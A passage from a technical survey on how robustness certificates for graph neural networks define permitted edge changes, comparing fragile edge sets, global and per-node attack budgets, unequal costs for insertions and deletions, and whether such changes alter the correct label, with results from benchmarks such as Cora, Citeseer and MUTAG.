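$$\mathcal{P}_2(A^*) = \{A \in \{0,1\}^{N \times N} : A_{u,v} \le A^*_{u,v} \text{ for all } u, v,\ \|A - A^*\|_0 \le B,\ \|A_v - A^*_v\|_0 \le b_v \text{ for all } v\}$$

Under the first condition, an entry can go from 1 to 0 but not from 0 to 1, so F = E. The factor of 2 disappears because the graph is directed.

The reason for the split is practical. An average MUTAG molecule has 18 nodes and therefore only 153 undirected pairs. An average graph in ENZYMES, a benchmark of protein structures, has 33 nodes and 528 pairs. A solver can at least attempt a problem of that size with every pair fragile. The node-classification benchmarks are much larger, with around 3,000 nodes and up to 3,703 features per node. But their average degree is only 1 to 3, so the two-hop neighbourhoods that matter for deletions are small, and the solvers solved every deletion-only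 instance almost immediately.

This makes the results for the two tasks hard to compare. "Robust" covers added edges for a molecule but not for a scientific paper in Cora, even though links between papers are probably easier to add than chemical bonds. A year later, Lu and colleagues also allowed only deletions in their experiments on directed graphs for node classification, but both additions and deletions on undirected graphs for graph classification. For the large graphs, then, F contains the edges the verifiers could handle, which are not necessarily the edges an attacker could change.

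### Which setting is harsher

Bojchevski and Günnemann found considerably more robust nodes when the attacker could only remove edges than when the attacker could also add them. For π-PPNP, their PageRank-based model, the share of robust nodes fell as the local budgets grew.

They also report that this agrees with earlier work by Zügner and colleagues on attacks. The result is to be expected, because an attacker can delete only three edges from a node with three incoming edges, but on Cora can choose from 2,704 missing ones and needs only the most damaging of them. Also, under mean aggregation, if a node's neighbours all belong to the same class and send the same message, deleting some of them leaves the mean unchanged, whereas inserting one from another class shifts it. Bojchevski and Günnemann found that nodes whose two-hop neighbourhood mostly shares their class were more robust.

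However, the experiment compared removing edges with both removing and inserting them, so it doesn't isolate the effect of insertions. It also used a model in which practically every node already influences every other, so an insertion strengthens an influence instead of creating one. In a network with two or three layers, an insertion can let a node influence another that it previously couldn't. The gap might be larger in such a network, but the experiment didn't test one.

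An attack that picked flips at random from a full-flip set would almost always insert edges, because nearly all the pairs in the set are missing edges. An attack's preference for insertions therefore doesn't show that they do more damage than deletions. Testing that would require comparing the best deletion with the best insertion at the same node. The answer also depends on the network and on F. In the five-node example used to introduce margins, deleting the edge from c changed the prediction under max aggregation, but the only available insertion did not.

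The results of Liu and colleagues can't settle the question because their insertion sets were much smaller than their deletion sets. On Amazon, a node has on average about 29 fragile incoming edges in the deletion test but only one fragile missing pair in the insertion test. A network could therefore look safer against insertions only because the attacker had fewer options. Even so, networks with mean aggregation were clearly less robust than the others to insertions on Amazon, and in one case a single added edge made a network classify a fraudulent account as genuine.

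### Protecting a spanning tree

One way to reduce F is to fix some of the existing edges. Bojchevski and Günnemann fixed the edges of a minimum spanning tree in all their settings, so that every node could still reach every other whatever the attacker did. They explain that a weaker condition would be enough and that fixing the tree only simplifies the presentation of their method, so the choice isn't a claim about attackers.

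Protecting a spanning tree does change the result, however. In the paper's version of Cora-ML, a tree that connects all 2,995 nodes needs 2,994 edges, more than a third of the graph's 8,416. The tree also protects the nodes that removal could affect most. If a node has only one edge, every spanning tree contains that edge, so the attacker can never cut the node off. The share of robust nodes under removal may therefore be higher than it would be if every edge were fragile.

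Some real attackers must keep a network connected, for instance because a disconnected one would trigger an alarm. Protecting one particular tree is stricter than requiring connectedness. In a triangle, an attacker can delete any one edge without disconnecting the nodes, but if two of the edges form a protected tree, the attacker can delete only the third. A certificate computed with the tree fixed could therefore fail to cover an attack that deletes a tree edge and leaves the graph connected. F can't express the connectedness requirement itself, because whether the graph stays connected depends on the combination of edges changed.

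### Sampling the missing edges

The random insertion sets of Liu and colleagues contain one missing edge into each node, or three for graph classification. The share of possible insertions they cover varies widely between graphs. For a MUTAG molecule with 18 nodes and 40 directed edges, three per node gives 54 of the 266 missing edges, or about a fifth. On Cora, one per node gives 2,708 of 7.3 million, or about one in 2,700.

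Their verifier, GNNev, is exact, but a footnote in their paper qualifies this for edge changes, calling it a "conditional exact verifier with respect to a given fragile edge set". GNNev determines whether any permitted combination of flips within that set can change the prediction. Any attack it finds also works in the larger set from which the sample came, but if it finds none, the pairs outside the sample remain untested.

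A "robust" result is then weak evidence about insertions in general. Take a Cora node with two incoming edges, so that 2,705 missing pairs point to it. Suppose that 10% of these pairs would change the prediction if inserted. A sample of one pair has a 90% chance of missing all the harmful ones, so the target would usually appear robust to direct insertions. The sample would need around 30 pairs pointing to that node to have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful pair, and almost 300 if only 1% were harmful. A determined attacker would look for the harmful pairs and has no reason to stay within the sample.

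Sampling is better suited to measuring the effect of accidental errors. When a few links chosen at random are missing from the records, the share of nodes that fail under a random F estimates how often the worst combination of those links would change a prediction. Several independent samples would make this estimate more informative, since another draw of F could give different results for the same nodes.

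We can choose F without sampling in several ways. If the graph is small, F can contain every pair of nodes, as in the molecule experiments of Lu and colleagues. In a large graph, F can contain every pair that satisfies a rule, such as all links that a given set of accounts could create. An exact result then covers an attacker we can describe in words, even if F is no larger than a random sample.

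At B = 1, the full-flip set is small enough to check by trying each flip. In a three-layer network, a single flip (u, v) can affect t only if v is t or has a path of at most two edges to t. If Cora has 20 such nodes, counting t, there are 20 × 2,707 = 54,140 relevant flips to try. At B = 2, the same flips give more than 1.4 billion combinations, not counting pairs of insertions in which one edge can affect t only through a neighbour added by the other.

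The remaining option is to use a model with a more convenient structure. For π-PPNP, Bojchevski and Günnemann could leave every pair outside the spanning tree fragile and still compute exact worst-case margins for all nodes without sampling. However, the method works only with per-node budgets and no global budget.

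## Setting the global and per-node budgets

The budgets limit how many of the pairs in F the attacker can flip together. Researchers write a budget as an absolute count, as a share of the edges or as a share of a node's degree. The three are hard to compare at a glance. On the usual benchmark graphs, for example, a budget of 5% of the edges allows far more than ten flips, though it may sound smaller.

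### Counts and edge shares

Attacks on a single node usually come with a count. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, for example, allow one flip, then two, and so on up to ten, until the prediction changes. Attacks on many nodes at once usually come with a share of the edges. On Cora, which has 5,429 edges and about two incoming edges per node, the two scales convert as follows:

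| Budget | Flips | Share of all edges | Multiple of the average in-degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single target, low end | 1 | 0.02% | 0.5 |
| Single target, high end | 10 | 0.18% | 5 |
| 1% of edges | 54 | 1% | 27 |
| 5% of edges | 271 | 5% | 135 |
| 25% of edges | 1,357 | 25% | 677 |

A budget of 5% is therefore 27 times the largest budget in the single-target tests, which makes it huge for an attacker who wants to change one prediction. It is modest for an attacker who wants to change every prediction, because it allows an average of only one flip for every ten nodes.

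A budget set as a share of edges also allows more flips relative to a single node's degree as the graph grows. Pubmed, another citation graph, has 44,324 edges, so 5% is 2,216 flips. That is nearly 1,000 times its average in-degree, which is only slightly higher than Cora's. A count or a share of the node's degree is therefore a better budget for comparing single nodes across graphs of different sizes.

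Percentages can also refer to different totals. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, take a share ε of the edges at the nodes under attack:

$$B = \left\lfloor \varepsilon \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{u \in T} d_u \right\rfloor$$

Here T is the set of targets and d_u is the degree of node u. If the targets are a tenth of Cora's nodes and have typical degrees, a 5% budget is about 27 flips instead of 271. This formula counts an edge between a target and a non-target as half an edge, while the formula of Akhondzadeh and colleagues counts it as a whole one, so the same percentage can give nearly twice as many flips under theirs. A paper that states its budget as a percentage should also give the resulting number of flips.

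### The 2019 degree rule

A per-node budget can be the same count everywhere, but two flips replace the only neighbour of a node of degree 1 and barely affect a node of degree 100. Most authors therefore tie the local budget to the degree. Bojchevski and Günnemann use

$$b_v = \max(d_v - 11 + s,\ 0)$$

where d_v is the number of edges that count at v in the clean graph and s is a setting they call the local attack strength. They justify a budget that grows with the degree by pointing out that high-degree nodes tend to be more robust. Gosch and colleagues use half the degree, rounded down, on most graphs and a quarter on the large citation graph arXiv. The rules give these budgets:

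| Degree | 2019 rule, s = 6 | 2019 rule, s = 10 | Half the degree | A quarter of the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 50 | 25 |

Under the 2019 rule, an attacker who can only delete edges must leave a fixed number at each node, which is one at s = 10 and five at s = 6. The share of edges the attacker can delete therefore rises with the node's degree. At s = 6, it is 17% for a node with six edges and 95% for a node with 100.

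At s = 6, nodes of degree five or less have a per-node budget of zero, so the attacker cannot change their own edges. Their predictions can still change, because the attacker can alter edges elsewhere and the PageRank-based model carries influence across the whole graph. But these nodes count as robust partly because the most direct attack on them is ruled out.

Many nodes must have a zero budget. Bojchevski and Günnemann kept only the largest connected part of each graph, which for Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes and 10,138 edges, or 3.6 outgoing edges per node. If every node has at least one outgoing edge, nearly half of the nodes must have five or fewer, and the true share is probably much higher. When s rises from 6 to 10, the share of robust nodes falls partly because these nodes have a budget for the first time. Reporting nodes with a zero budget separately would show how much of the robustness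 comes from the budget rule.

At s = 10, by contrast, the local budget is too loose to have any effect in the deletion-only setting. It allows up to d_v − 1 deletions at each node v, but the fixed spanning tree already protects at least one of the node's outgoing edges.

### Adding a global budget

Local budgets alone can allow a very powerful attack. At s = 10, they sum to 7,328 deletions on Cora-ML, or 72% of its edges, although the fixed tree lowers the number the attacker can make. The attacker can use all the permitted deletions against a single target.

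Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore also tested a global budget, with deletions only and a random sample of 150 test nodes. Adding it to the local budgets clearly increased the share of certified nodes, but the gain shrank as the global budget grew. They show the gain only as curves, without percentages. On Citeseer, another citation graph, the global budget made a larger difference at s = 10 than at s = 6, as one would expect if the local budgets at s = 10 exclude almost nothing.

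Their exact method cannot handle a global budget, so they switched to an incomplete method, which left some nodes undecided. Some of those nodes may also be robust, so the true gain for the sampled nodes is at least as large as the measured gain.

### What a global budget allows at one node

A global budget without per-node budgets has the reverse weakness, because the attacker can use all of it on a small set of nodes. On Cora, replacing both incoming edges of a typical node takes two deletions and two insertions, so an attacker with 271 flips could do this to 67 nodes. Those nodes would lose all their original neighbours, even though the graph would keep at least 95% of its original edges.

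Gosch and colleagues ran PR-BCD, a gradient-based attack with only a global budget, against a graph convolutional network on Cora-ML, with budgets of 10% and 25%. They report in the text that most of the successfully attacked nodes had more edges changed than they originally had, but in the figure caption they write only "a notable amount". They consider this many changes unreasonable because studies of single-target attacks don't go far beyond the target's degree, and because changes of that size often alter the node's correct label too.

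They also illustrate the mismatch with Cora-ML, where 5% of the edges is 798 changes, while the average degree is 5.68 and most nodes have a degree below three. The figure of 798 seems to count each undirected edge twice. With 2,810 nodes, an average degree of 5.68 means about 7,980 undirected edges, and 5% of those is 399. The mismatch remains large, since 399 is still about 70 times the average degree.

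Attacks can also do damage with flips that are more spread out. Akhondzadeh and colleagues attacked the same kind of network with an evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidate sets of flips, combines the best ones and changes some flips at random. With no local limit imposed, their attack lowered accuracy more than PR-BCD did, but it would have broken a 50% local limit less often because its flips were less concentrated. The concentration that Gosch and colleagues saw therefore partly reflects how PR-BCD searches. A local budget prevents extreme changes at single nodes, but an attack with a large global budget can still do damage.

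Per-node budgets can also reduce a verifier's work. Suppose node v has a budget b_v of 2, and five existing edges into v are still undecided in the search of Lu and colleagues. Once the search removes two of them, the other three must stay, so the program can keep them without trying both options.

### Local limits in attacks

Certificates have included local budgets since 2019, but according to Gosch and colleagues, their LR-BCD was the first attack on many nodes at once to include them. It extends PR-BCD, which temporarily treats each flip as a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts a random block of these numbers in the direction that does the most damage. LR-BCD then sorts the candidate flips from highest to lowest value. It accepts a flip if it fits within the global budget and the local budgets of the nodes at both ends, and stops when the global budget runs out.

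They compared the two attacks on an ordinary graph convolutional network, with a tenth of the nodes as targets. The local limit was half the degree. The table gives the percentage of targets that the network still classified correctly:

| Global budget (share of the targets' edges) | Cora-ML, local limits | Cora-ML, no local limits | Citeseer, local limits | Citeseer, no local limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
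| No attack | 82.5 | 82.5 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| 5% | 66.0 | 66.2 | 62.5 | 59.3 |
| 10% | 59.2 | 57.4 | 54.7 | 51.7 |
| 25% | 48.5 | 38.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |

On Cora-ML, per-node budgets made almost no difference when the global budget was 5% but saved more than ten percentage points when it was 25%. An attack with a small global budget may seldom reach the per-node limits, while one with a large budget can keep flipping edges at a node unless a per-node limit stops it.

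The order reversed on a set of artificial graphs, where accuracy with a 25% global budget was 45.1% with local limits and 47.1% without them. Removing a limit cannot raise the true worst-case accuracy, so the difference must come from noise or from an attack that missed more damaging edge changes. Akhondzadeh and colleagues later added a local limit to their evolutionary search and report that it consistently did more damage than LR-BCD.

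They instead describe the limit as a cap on how much a node's degree may grow, for example by at most 50%. Read literally, this is much weaker than a cap on flips. An attacker could replace all the neighbours of a degree-4 node without changing its degree, whereas a budget of two flips allows only one replacement.

### Local limits in training

Budgets also determine which changes a network learns to resist during adversarial training. At every step, the training program attacks the current network within these budgets and then adjusts the weights to classify the altered graph correctly.

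Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN, a model that learns how much weight to give to neighbours at each distance, with a global budget of 20%. Without per-node budgets, the model trained on a small social network learned to ignore almost all edges. Ignoring edges makes a model robust to changes in them, but it removes the reason for using a graph. With per-node budgets, the model kept using the edges. On Citeseer, the weights learned without per-node budgets also resembled those that earlier work had associated with graphs whose edges carry no information.

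The accuracies show a less one-sided picture. The next table gives results for an attack budget of 25%, obtained by adding the differences in the paper to its baseline:

| Graph | Training attack | No attack | Attack with local limits | Attack without local limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | With local limits | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
| Citeseer | Without local limits | 72.6 | 68.5 | 64.3 |
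| Cora-ML | With local limits | 83.3 | 74.4 | 60.8 |
| Cora-ML | Without local limits | 82.5 | 76.7 | 69.0 |

On Citeseer, each model did best against the kind of attack it had trained on, and Gosch and colleagues use this example to argue that the permitted changes should match the application. On Cora-ML, the model trained without local limits did better against both attacks. These results average only three random splits, and the smaller gaps are within the reported errors. Training without local limits lowered ordinary accuracy by only about one percentage point on Citeseer and Cora-ML, and by about 2.5 on Cora. The case for local limits in training therefore depends more on what the model learns from the graph than on a consistent gain in robustness.

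Bojchevski and Günnemann had earlier trained their model with local budgets alone, using worst-case margins instead of an attack. On Citeseer with deletions only, training at s = 10 raised the share of certified nodes by around 13% at that same strength, the largest gain at any strength. It also gave a more robust model overall than training at s = 6, with the same predictive performance. Even with this larger budget, the fixed tree ensured that no node lost all its edges.

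### A fresh budget for each target or one for all

Liu and colleagues define robustness for one target node at a time, as most certificates do. For each target, the attacker starts from the clean graph with the full budget. The percentages in attack papers usually describe a single altered graph in which all targets share one budget. The same B is a far more severe test when the attacker can use all of it on each target.

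Lu and colleagues found 580 Cora nodes for which one well-chosen deletion changes the prediction. All 580 count as vulnerable if the attacker gets a new budget of one deletion for each target, but an attacker with one deletion for the whole graph can change only the predictions that depend on the deleted edge. For this reason, Bojchevski and Günnemann note that the share of nodes that are both correct and certified is only a lower bound on accuracy under a shared attack. Certificates for shared budgets can give a better bound by considering all targets together.

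A per-target certificate can still apply to a larger attack shared across targets. Suppose a certificate covers ten flips for a target t, and an attacker makes 271 flips across the graph. If at most ten of them can influence t in the altered graph, undoing the others leaves t's prediction unchanged, so the certificate applies. This works well in a network with two or three layers and a small receptive field. It fails if local budgets allow the attacker to concentrate the flips around t.

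Finding the worst attack under a shared budget is hard because the attacker must both choose the flips and divide them among the targets. Akhondzadeh and colleagues split the targets on arXiv into groups, gave each group part of the budget and attacked the groups in turn. Although this covers far fewer combinations than a joint search over all targets, it lowered accuracy to 47.6% with a 10% budget, compared with 63.5% for the joint search. The joint search had missed much stronger attacks, so a shared-budget result from one attack can seriously overstate robustness.

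*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) points out that targets often have neighbours in common, so a shared budget based on the sum or average of their degrees can be too large. If five fraudulent accounts all trade with the same ten partners, their degrees add up to 50, although they have only ten neighbours between them. The paper studies an attacker who adds new nodes, and it bases the number of new nodes on how many direct neighbours the targets have, with an upper limit.

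### Separate limits and unequal costs

A single B treats insertions and deletions as equally difficult, which is rarely true. A specification can instead set separate limits, B₊ for insertions and B₋ for deletions. Gosch and colleagues report one certificate for up to three insertions with no deletions and another for up to five deletions with no insertions, but neither covers a combination of the two. Setting B₊ = 3 and B₋ = 5 in a single specification would cover every combination within those limits, up to eight flips in all.

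The other refinement is to give flips different costs. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, measure the distance between two graphs with separate costs for insertions and deletions. For edge changes, the budget becomes

$$c_+ \cdot |\tilde{E} \setminus E| + c_- \cdot |E \setminus \tilde{E}| \le B$$

When both costs equal 1, the budget is the ordinary global budget. Setting one cost to infinity forbids that kind of flip. According to Schuchardt and colleagues, the existing deterministic certificates could handle only costs of 1 and infinity. They extend each of those certificates, including the one by Bojchevski and Günnemann, to other costs. Most of the extensions require solving a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most damaging flips whose total cost fits the budget. Solving it is fast when there are only two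 different costs, even with local budgets.

In the earlier example with five fragile pairs, B was 2 and each change used one unit of the budget, so an attacker could change the prediction by deleting the edge from a and inserting the edge from d. If an insertion instead uses two units and a deletion uses one, this attack needs three. The attacker can then make either one insertion or up to two deletions, which leaves nine permitted graphs instead of 16. The worst-case margin rises from −0.5 to 0.5, so the prediction is robust. Raising B to 3 permits the original attack again.

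Assigning different costs to edge changes is useful when the evaluator can estimate what an attacker has to spend. Suppose inserting a fake edge costs one euro, deleting a genuine one costs ten, and the attacker has 20 euros. The attacker can insert 20 edges, delete two, or insert ten and delete one. If all changes had equal cost, B would have to be 20 to allow the 20 insertions, but that budget would also allow 20 deletions, which would cost the attacker 200 euros.

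## Checking that a permitted change leaves the correct label alone

Budgets limit how much of the graph an attacker can change, but they don't guarantee that the correct label stays the same. A certificate requires the same prediction on every admissible graph, which is right only if the same class is correct on all of them. Suppose a payment network links an account to four long-standing customers, and the budgets allow eight flips at the account. The attacker can replace all four customers with known fraudsters. If the account really trades only with fraudsters now, an investigator might reasonably stop considering it genuine. If the correct label has changed, a model that still predicts "genuine" would be wrong but would count as robust.

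The correct label of an image is whatever a person sees in it, so researchers can check whether a change affects the label by showing people the altered image. Nobody can check a large graph by eye. A node's label also usually comes from outside the graph, such as from a fraud investigation or a laboratory test, and nobody can repeat these for a graph that exists only inside a verifier. Researchers have therefore looked for measurable properties that an altered graph should preserve.

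### Tests on the degree distribution

Zügner and colleagues required the degrees of the altered graph to look as if they came from the same distribution as before. In many real networks the degrees roughly follow a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree d is proportional to d^(−α). Let D_G be the list of degrees in graph G, leaving out nodes below some minimum degree d_min. The exponent is estimated as

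$$\alpha_G \approx 1 + |D_G| \left[ \sum_{d \in D_G} \log \frac{d}{d_{\min} - \tfrac{1}{2}} \right]^{-1}$$

The test fits one exponent to the clean graph G, one to the altered graph G̃ and one to the two lists combined. If ℓ is the log-likelihood of a list under its own fitted exponent, the test statistic is

$$\Lambda = 2\left[\ell(D_G) + \ell(D_{\tilde{G}}) - \ell(D_G \cup D_{\tilde{G}})\right]$$

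A large Λ means that two separate power laws fit much better than a shared one. The Nettack attack accepts a flip only if Λ stays below about 0.004. This corresponds to a p-value of 0.95, so two independent samples from the same power law would fail this test 95% of the time. The threshold is this strict because a person looking for tampering would rather investigate false alarms than miss a real attack.

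The threshold is less strict than it seems because the altered graph shares nearly all its degrees with the clean graph and so isn't an independent sample. Λ starts at exactly zero and grows only as the degrees change.

The more serious weakness is that a node's degree doesn't depend on which nodes it is linked to. In a simple construction from *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023), an attacker starts with an edge between two nodes i and j of one class and an edge between two nodes u and v of another, and replaces them with edges from i to v and from u to j. Every node keeps its degree, so Λ is still zero, but all four nodes have exchanged a neighbour of their own class for one of the other class. The exchange uses four flips in total and two at each node. An attacker with a large budget can repeat it until most edges join nodes of different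 classes. The test also assumes a power law, which many real graphs don't follow.

*Structack* (2021) also compares the distributions of local clustering coefficients (the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that are linked to each other), but an exchange of edges that neither creates nor destroys a triangle leaves these coefficients unchanged too. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) proposes measuring the change in degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree. Gosch and colleagues show that exchanging edges between nodes with matching degrees also leaves this measure unchanged. They note that the very effective attacks in that paper changed assortativity by less than 1% on Cora and Pubmed.

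*Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) still relies on the degree test to keep attacks unnoticeable. The test can do that where a platform monitors its degree statistics, but passing it is not evidence that the correct labels are unchanged.

### Tests on the similarity of neighbours

A measure that uses node features comes closer to the label, since neighbours of the same class often have similar features. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, define the homophily of node u as

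$$h_u = \mathrm{sim}(r_u, X_u), \qquad r_u = \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\, X_j$$

Here X_u is the feature vector of u, r_u is a weighted sum of its neighbours' features, and sim is usually cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for vectors pointing opposite ways. The constraint limits how far the distribution of h_u over the whole graph may shift.

Chen and colleagues designed their similarity constraint for attacks that inject new nodes. If an attack can optimise the new nodes' features freely, they become less and less like their targets. This does a lot of damage to an undefended network, but a defence can remove most of the harm by deleting edges between dissimilar nodes. A hard limit on dissimilarity was impractical because it would cut every injected edge, so they gave the attack a bonus for keeping injected nodes similar to their neighbours.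 The resulting attack got past such defences and outperformed earlier injection attacks in tests on six benchmarks with 38 defended models.

The limit is much less useful for edge flips between existing nodes, whose features the attacker can't choose. Chen and colleagues found that such flips barely moved the homophily distribution. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) reports a similar result for an injection attack that could add only real users with their real features. For several models, larger budgets raised the measured homophily. No altered test graph had lower homophily than the graphs in the training data, so a cut-off based on the training data would have flagged none of them.

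An attacker can also change a node's likely class while preserving its homophily, h_u. In a large graph, some nodes of the other class will happen to have features much like the target's, and linking the target to them hardly changes h_u. Gosch and colleagues based one of their attacks on this.

### Artificial graphs with a known best classifier

To find out how often permitted changes affect the correct label, Gosch and colleagues generated graphs for which they could calculate that label. They used a contextual stochastic block model, which assigns each node to one of two classes at random with equal probability and draws its features from a normal distribution centred on a point for its class. The model links two nodes with probability p = 0.63% if they share a class and q = 0.15% if they don't. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, the average node has about 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7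 of the other, almost the same as in Cora.

K is the distance between the two class centres in standard deviations, so a larger K makes the features more informative about the class. At K = 0.1, no classifier can exceed 50.8% accuracy from features alone, but using the edges as well raises this limit to 89.7%. At K = 5, features alone are enough for 99.3%.

Because the recipe is known, so is the best possible classifier. It picks the more probable class of a node given the node's features, its edges and the labels of all other nodes. Let s be the number of the target's neighbours in its own class and o the number in the other. If the two classes are equally large, the log-odds in favour of the target's class work out as

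$$\text{log-odds} = \text{feature term} + (s - o)\,\log\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}$$

With these values of p and q, the logarithm is about 1.44. Deleting an edge to a node of the same class lowers s − o by one, and so does inserting an edge to a node of the other class. Gosch and colleagues prove that these are the most effective flips. Take a target with three neighbours of its own class and one of the other. At K = 1, typical features add 0.5, so the log-odds are 2 × 1.44 + 0.5 = 3.38. Two of these flips lower the log-odds to 0.50, and a third lowers them to −0.94. The other class is now more likely, so Gosch and colleagues consider the correct label to have changed.

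They can then separate two kinds of failure that an ordinary robustness test confuses. Both definitions require the network and the best classifier to agree on the clean graph:

| After the change | Network keeps its prediction | Network changes its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Best classifier keeps the class | Correct | Adversarial example |
| Best classifier changes the class | Over-robust | Correct |

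A network is over-robust at a node if a permitted change to the graph makes another class correct for that node but the network keeps its original prediction. A certificate guarantees that no permitted change alters the prediction, even when the prediction should change.

### How often common budgets go too far

For each value of K, Gosch and colleagues generated ten graphs and added 1,000 new nodes to each, one at a time. They linked each new node to as many nodes of the other class as the budget allowed, and checked whether the best classifier changed its answer. The table gives the percentage of nodes for which it did:

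| Flips allowed at the target | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 35.9 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 58.5 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 76.5 | 66.6 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| The node's degree | 75.7 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| The node's degree plus 2 | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

At K = 1, then, a network that never changed its prediction within three flips would be wrong on at least one permitted graph for nearly half of the nodes. However, the percentages are shares of nodes, and the table doesn't show what share of the permitted graphs changes a node's correct label. That share may be small for a given node.

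The formula also applies to budgets tied to the degree. If the features are uninformative, s − o stays positive under a budget of half the degree only when more than three quarters of the neighbours share the target's class. In Cora, 81% do on average, so this budget is close to the limit for an average node and over it for many others.

Gosch and colleagues then measured how much of a network's apparent robustness lies past the point of label change. For each node they counted the flips that the prediction survived, divided by the degree and averaged over the nodes. They repeated the count using only flips that left the label intact. If a node survives four flips but its label changes at the third, half of its robustness is over-robustness. These are the results at K = 0.5 with a budget equal to the degree:

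| Model | Accuracy (%) | Over-robust share, weak attack (%) | Over-robust share, Nettack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that ignores edges | 57.2 | 35.6 | 26.4 |
| Graph convolutional network | 71.5 | 30.3 | 11.4 |
| GraphSAGE (message passing) | 70.6 | 32.3 | 17.7 |
| Label propagation | 89.2 | 13.7 | 5.4 |
| Graph convolutional network with label propagation | 86.1 | 20.9 | 3.6 |

The weak attack links the target to the nodes in the other class whose features are most similar to its own. These links change the correct label as fast as any others but do little to mislead a network that relies on features. Nettack changes the network's prediction sooner, so less of the robustness is measured after the correct label has changed. A certificate covers every attack, so on a node certified at this budget, the network behaves like the one in the first row, whose prediction no edge can affect.

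Label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges, does much better on both accuracy and over-robustness. This suggests that some of the networks' over-robustness comes from missing information, because the best classifier uses the labels of the target's neighbours, while an ordinary graph network takes only their features as input. Adding label propagation to the networks reduced their over-robustness without lowering their accuracy at this K.

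In the same experiments, Gosch and colleagues ran Nettack with and without the degree test on a second family of artificial graphs, which do have power-law degrees. The measured over-robustness was almost the same either way, and in one setting it was higher with the test.

They also prove that accuracy and robustness do not conflict for a newly added node if the definition of robustness accounts for changes in the correct label. The best classifier is perfectly robust in this sense because its prediction changes exactly when the correct label does. The two goals can conflict again if a specification requires the same prediction on every graph it permits.

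### What carries over to real graphs

Most nodes in Cora also have only a few neighbours, so a few edge flips can replace a node's neighbourhood, whatever process created the graph. The percentages in the table don't carry over to Cora, because they depend on two classes of equal size, features with a bell-shaped distribution and edges that form independently. Cora has seven classes and features that record words, and nobody knows which value of K would correspond to it.

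Real graphs lack a known best classifier, so over-robustness can't be measured on them directly. Gosch and colleagues instead counted how many edges to nodes of another class they could add to a node in Cora-ML before a graph convolutional network changed its prediction. Most nodes withstood several times as many added edges as they originally had. Half of the nodes with a single neighbour withstood more than ten. These results suggest over-robustness, but the attack was a variant of a weak one, and Gosch and colleagues call their interpretation of the most robust quarter of nodes a conjecture.

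It is harder to decide whether edges can change the correct label at all. In the artificial graphs, the coin toss fixes a node's class before any edge exists, so a hostile edge changes only what an observer should believe about the class. Similarly, a paper on neural networks remains one however many biology papers cite it, and a fraudster who buys links to honest accounts is still a fraudster. If the attacker has faked the edges, a network that keeps its original prediction is correct and should not be called over-robust. If the edges are real, for example because someone has taken over an honest account and is using it for fraud, the network should respond to them. The same altered graph can arise in both ways, so the evaluator has to decide which case the specification describes.

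### Distances based on symmetry

Schuchardt and colleagues start from changes that certainly leave the label alone. Renumbering the nodes of a graph can alter many entries of its adjacency matrix, but it is still the same graph. Take a path with edges 1–2 and 2–3. If nodes 1 and 2 exchange numbers, the edges become 1–2 and 1–3, which looks like one deletion and one insertion. A sensible distance between the two versions is zero. They therefore define the distance between adjacency matrices A and A′ as the smallest number of differing entries over all renumberings:

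$$\hat{d}(A, A') = \min_{P} \|A - P A' P^{\top}\|_0$$

The matrix P reorders the nodes. The result is called the graph edit distance. The expected output has to be renumbered the same way, so in the example, node 1 should now receive the prediction node 2 had before.

In a message-passing network, renumbering the nodes only reorders the predictions. A certificate for B edge flips therefore also covers every renumbered version of the permitted graphs, with no extra computation. The correct answer is known for every graph this adds.

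The method of Schuchardt and colleagues doesn't determine which of the B edge flips preserve the label. They acknowledge that the correct label is usually unknown, which has limited experiments on this question to simple artificial data or human judges. Their method avoids the problem for symmetries, but otherwise still relies on B being small. They also warn against choosing a very large distance just to include all symmetric versions of a graph, because it would also include graphs that should get different predictions.

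### Molecules

Flipping one edge can change a molecule substantially. The graphs in MUTAG represent chemical compounds, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and the label records whether the compound causes mutations in bacteria. Inserting a bond can give an atom more bonds than its element can form. For example, a chlorine atom in these compounds has one bond, and adding a second produces an impossible molecule. Such a molecule has no correct label because nobody can make it and test it.

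Other flips produce a real but different compound. Deleting the bond that attaches a group of atoms to the rest of the molecule may remove the part that makes it mutagenic, and the network should then change its prediction. Unlike a paper's topic, mutagenicity depends on the structure itself, so the correct label can change when the structure does.

The robustness figures that Lu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues published for MUTAG don't show how many of the attacks used a possible molecule whose correct label had stayed the same. A low share of "robust" results therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model made many genuine errors.

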